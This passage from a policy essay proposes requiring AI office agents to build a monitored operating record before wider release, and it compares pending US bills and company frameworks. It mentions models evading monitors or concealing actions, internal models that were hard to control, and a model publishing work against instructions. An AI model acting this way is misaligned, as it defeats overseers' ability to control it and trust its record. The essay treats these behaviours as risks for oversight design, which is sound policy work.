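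Missed failures weaken the result too. If reviewers caught only half of the harms, the developer would need 60 million apparently clean tasks to support the same claim. One way to estimate the share they catch is to plant records of known failures in the log and count how many the reviewers find.

People could not read the records of all 30 million tasks, which would take 500,000 hours at one minute each. An AI monitor would have to do most of the checking, with people reviewing what it flags. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about once in every 1,600 coding tasks. At that rate, the office trial would produce about 19,000 flags, which twenty people could review in about a month if each flag took ten minutes.

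These flags are near misses, and the trial would measure their rate within days. The regulator could set a limit for them as well as for serious harms. For example, the rule might have these stop conditions:

- After any serious harm, no new users join until investigators have found the cause.
- If near misses exceed one in 5,000 tasks, the trial returns to its previous stage.
- If the model tries to evade the monitor or conceal what it has done, the trial stops at once, because the rest of the record depends on the monitor.
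- If the developer doesn't deliver complete logs on time, the tasks in that period don't count.

Somebody outside the company must be able to apply these conditions, because OpenAI went ahead with both the GPT-4o update and GPT-5.6 despite warnings.

The developer may also want to restrict the model during the trial, for instance by capping payments at $1,000 and holding each for a day. This would protect the public well, but a clean record under the cap would provide little evidence of how the model would handle larger payments. Removing the cap should therefore count as a new stage.

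### When does the count start again?

The reset rule could identify each version by a hash of its weights and its standing instructions, and sort changes like this:

| Change | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| It can only restrict the model | A filter that blocks suspicious payments | Repeat a broad set of tests |
| Small | A reworded instruction, or brief fine-tuning | Repeat the tests, then complete 8 million clean tasks |
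| Large | A newly trained model, or access to a new payment system | Start again from the first stage |

The figure of 8 million is roughly the share of the original record needed in Zhao and colleagues' example when the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. Reaching it with 20,000 users would take eight days, plus the two-week wait. A developer that couldn't justify 99% confidence would have to treat the change as a large one.

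The rule should also limit how many small changes can be made in a row, because small risks add up, as with heart implants. It might require a full record after every tenth small change.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a definition that could support a reset rule. The bill's July text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of its weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. The definition focuses on deployment, much as California's list of changes does for cars, but another part of the bill seems to treat fine-tuning as a substantial modification too. The criteria would have to settle whether retraining a model counts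 as a substantial modification when people keep using it in the same way.

### Who could check the record?

The developer holds the logs and benefits from finishing quickly, so it shouldn't be the only one to check them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

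OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Access like METR's would probably be enough to check most of an operating history. A verifier inside the company could confirm which version was running, compare the number of tasks in the log with the number customers paid for, and choose its own random sample to read. It could also plant the test failures. Its report would be a few counts and dates, so the company would have little reason to redact it. A delay would do more damage than redaction, because the regulator would need the report before deciding on the next stage.

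Some of the evidence would be held outside the developer. A payment to the wrong person may look like a completed task in the developer's log and appear as a mistake only in the customer's accounts. The verifier would need to contact customers, and customers would have to agree when they joined that outsiders might read some of their documents.

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The White House is moving in the same direction and has given frontier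 developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

A verifier that depends on the developer for its income may be lenient. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The July FRONTIER text would give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

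There may not be enough people to check operating histories yet. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist. Much of the checking is counting, which is easier than judging whether a model could help to build a weapon, so an accounting firm could do part of it.

### What do the current proposals ask for?

Proposals to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs come closest to an operating history requirement. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a combination of minimum required experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They doubt that a simple version would suit the most capable models, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows how likely many of the harms are, the harms may spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. The office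 rule avoids some of these problems by covering one job and one fixed version, but it would leave out most of what a general-purpose model can do.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, drew a more encouraging conclusion in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasised that the FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce information about their products that they might otherwise never collect. An operating history rule would have the same effect. Most existing records of failures by AI agents are inside the companies.

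In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that frontier models undergo technical testing and audits, as aircraft do, and that the government be able to block or reverse their release. He says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws out of concern that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His proposal follows the part of aviation regulation that applies before an aircraft enters service, but has no equivalent of the 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA required before long flights over water.

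Anthropic's framework would require developers to test their most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, have an independent evaluator review it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic offers several options for letting a government agency block or deter unsafe releases. The framework does not require developers to meet a minimum period or amount of use.

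A later draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October, was less popular with safety advocates. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

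Three bills pending in Congress would go further than requiring transparency. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The original FRONTIER Act has been in House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July text would require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. An independent auditor would check every year that they were following it. The framework would not have to include a record of use. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

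The July version would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which would provide some of the evidence that an operating history needs. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident don't have to involve any harm. One of those three is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A regulator could count these near misses, but to calculate a rate it would also need to know how much people had used the model.

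Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require advanced models to be approved before release, and independent organisations would do the evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet government standards. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to show they have "done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. At its 2025 pace, Anthropic would release about six more Opus models in that time.

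| Proposal | Tests | Approval before release | Staged access | Minimum record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-style approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it copies drug trials | Minimum experiments, with no figure for AI |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No, but options for blocking | Not required | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No, but a power to block | None described | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | None described | None described |
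| SAFE AI Act | Yes, including before internal use | Must meet government standards | None described | None described |

For the three bills, the last two columns follow Hashim and colleagues' comparison, which mentions neither staged access nor a minimum record.

This makes sense because the July FRONTIER text, like the developers' own safety frameworks, covers rare catastrophes, which tests suit better than an operating record does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that destroys a company's database would usually cause far too little damage to meet that definition, so an operating history rule would fit better in a separate law on AI agents, or in the rules for a particular industry such as banking.

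### What would the delay cost?

During the trial, most people would have to keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's added benefit. Suppose the new model would save each of a million waiting office workers five more minutes a day than the old one. Over 85 days they would lose about 7 million hours, worth about $280 million at $40 an hour.

A release without any trial could cost more or less than this, depending on how bad the model is. In the example above, a model with ten times the permitted harm rate would cause about 150 harms among a million users in the three days before anybody switched it off. At $1 million per harm, that is $150 million, so the full trial would cost more than it saved. A model with a hundred times the permitted rate would cause about $1.5 billion of harm in the same three days. The trial would then be worth its cost if the chance of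 the model being that bad were at least one in five.

But such a model would cause about one harm a day among 2,000 users, so a one-week trial would almost certainly catch it, rather than an 85-day one. The trial and the two-week wait would together cost about $70 million, which is worth paying even if there is only a 5% chance that the model is that bad. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few weeks, so the regulator should be reluctant to require a longer trial.

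This calculation doesn't account for who is harmed. The workers who save time may not be the people whose money or records the model loses, and some harms can't be repaired with money. It also assumes that people notice a fault within three days. If a fault corrupted accounts for 90 days before anybody noticed, a million users would suffer about 4,500 harms even at the lower of the two rates. The longer trial would then be much easier to justify, but only if the rule also waited longer before counting a task as clean.

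Requiring a record of use is not a good way to slow AI development as a whole. In Lifland's article on Amodei's plan, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That estimate is for a training delay at one company, not a required record of use. A rule for public releases could slow research even less, since the developer could keep training new models while the trial ran.

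### Small companies, foreign rivals and downloadable models

A required operating record favours companies that already have many customers. A developer with 10 million users could give the new model to one in 500 of them and collect 30 million tasks in a month. A start-up with 2,000 customers would need all of them to use the model for 300 days to collect as many. Audits add a fixed cost that large companies can more easily afford. The AI industry objected to the audit and data-sharing duties in the draft that came before FRONTIER, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

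FRONTIER's sponsors responded to this kind of objection by exempting smaller companies. In the July text, the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Reviews by licensed verifiers apply to developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says this leaves smaller companies free to build new technology.

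That works for catastrophic risks as long as only expensive models pose them, but not for office agents, because a small company's agent can delete a database as easily as a large one's. A better rule would limit how much each company can expand instead of barring it from the market. A start-up whose agent had completed 3 million clean tasks could sell to enough customers to produce the next 27 million. It would earn money while it built its record, and might never need the full 30 million if it stayed small.

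Foreign competitors are a harder problem. A country can require the same record from everyone who sells to its customers, as it does for drugs and aircraft, so its own companies need not be at a disadvantage at home. But they might still lose customers abroad to rivals that can release sooner. International agreement would help, and it has some support inside the industry. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Requiring records for office agents is a different aim, but both would need countries to trust one another's evidence.

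A model can't go through a staged trial once its weights are public, but the developer could build a record by running the model on its own machines before publishing them. That record would be useful evidence of how the model performs for people who run it unchanged with similar safeguards. It would not cover someone who removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model, so the developer would also have to test how dangerous others could make it. The July FRONTIER text treats the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a good record as a hosted service wouldn't automatically justify publishing the model.

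If the developer is abroad and has already published the weights, the regulator could place the requirement on the business that sells an office agent built on them. That business chooses the agent's tools and has its logs. Nobody could enforce the rule on a person who runs the same weights at home, but a single user completes far fewer tasks.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that delays only public release could widen the gap between the models developers use and those available to everyone else. People in the industry already worry about this gap. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can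 be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

If that happened, the developers would have the benefits of the best models to themselves, and the public would know little about the risks. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, published work outside the company against its instructions while only staff were using it.

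The rule could also cover developers' own internal use of their models. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a developer's staff use a model, and ARI asks for the same in its letter. Anthropic's framework would include internal models in its risk reports if they were substantially riskier than the public ones. The July FRONTIER text is less consistent. It would require developers to explain how they decide on internal use, but it defines "deploy" as making a model available to others.

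Internal use could be the first stage of the office rule. A developer with 2,000 employees could complete the first 3 million tasks in 30 days with its own staff, as long as it kept the model away from its most sensitive systems and let a verifier see the logs. The staff would be more likely than ordinary customers to notice a failure. But their work would be unusual, so the regulator would still need to include other kinds of offices in the second stage.

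Developers would probably resist a rule on internal use more than a limit on public release, because it would restrict the use of new models in their own research. The regulator could let low-risk uses begin immediately and require an operating record only before the model gained wider powers, such as permission to change the company's security settings or train its successor. A model too dangerous to release would go through only these internal stages, and outsiders would know whether it had passed them only if the verifier could publish the result.
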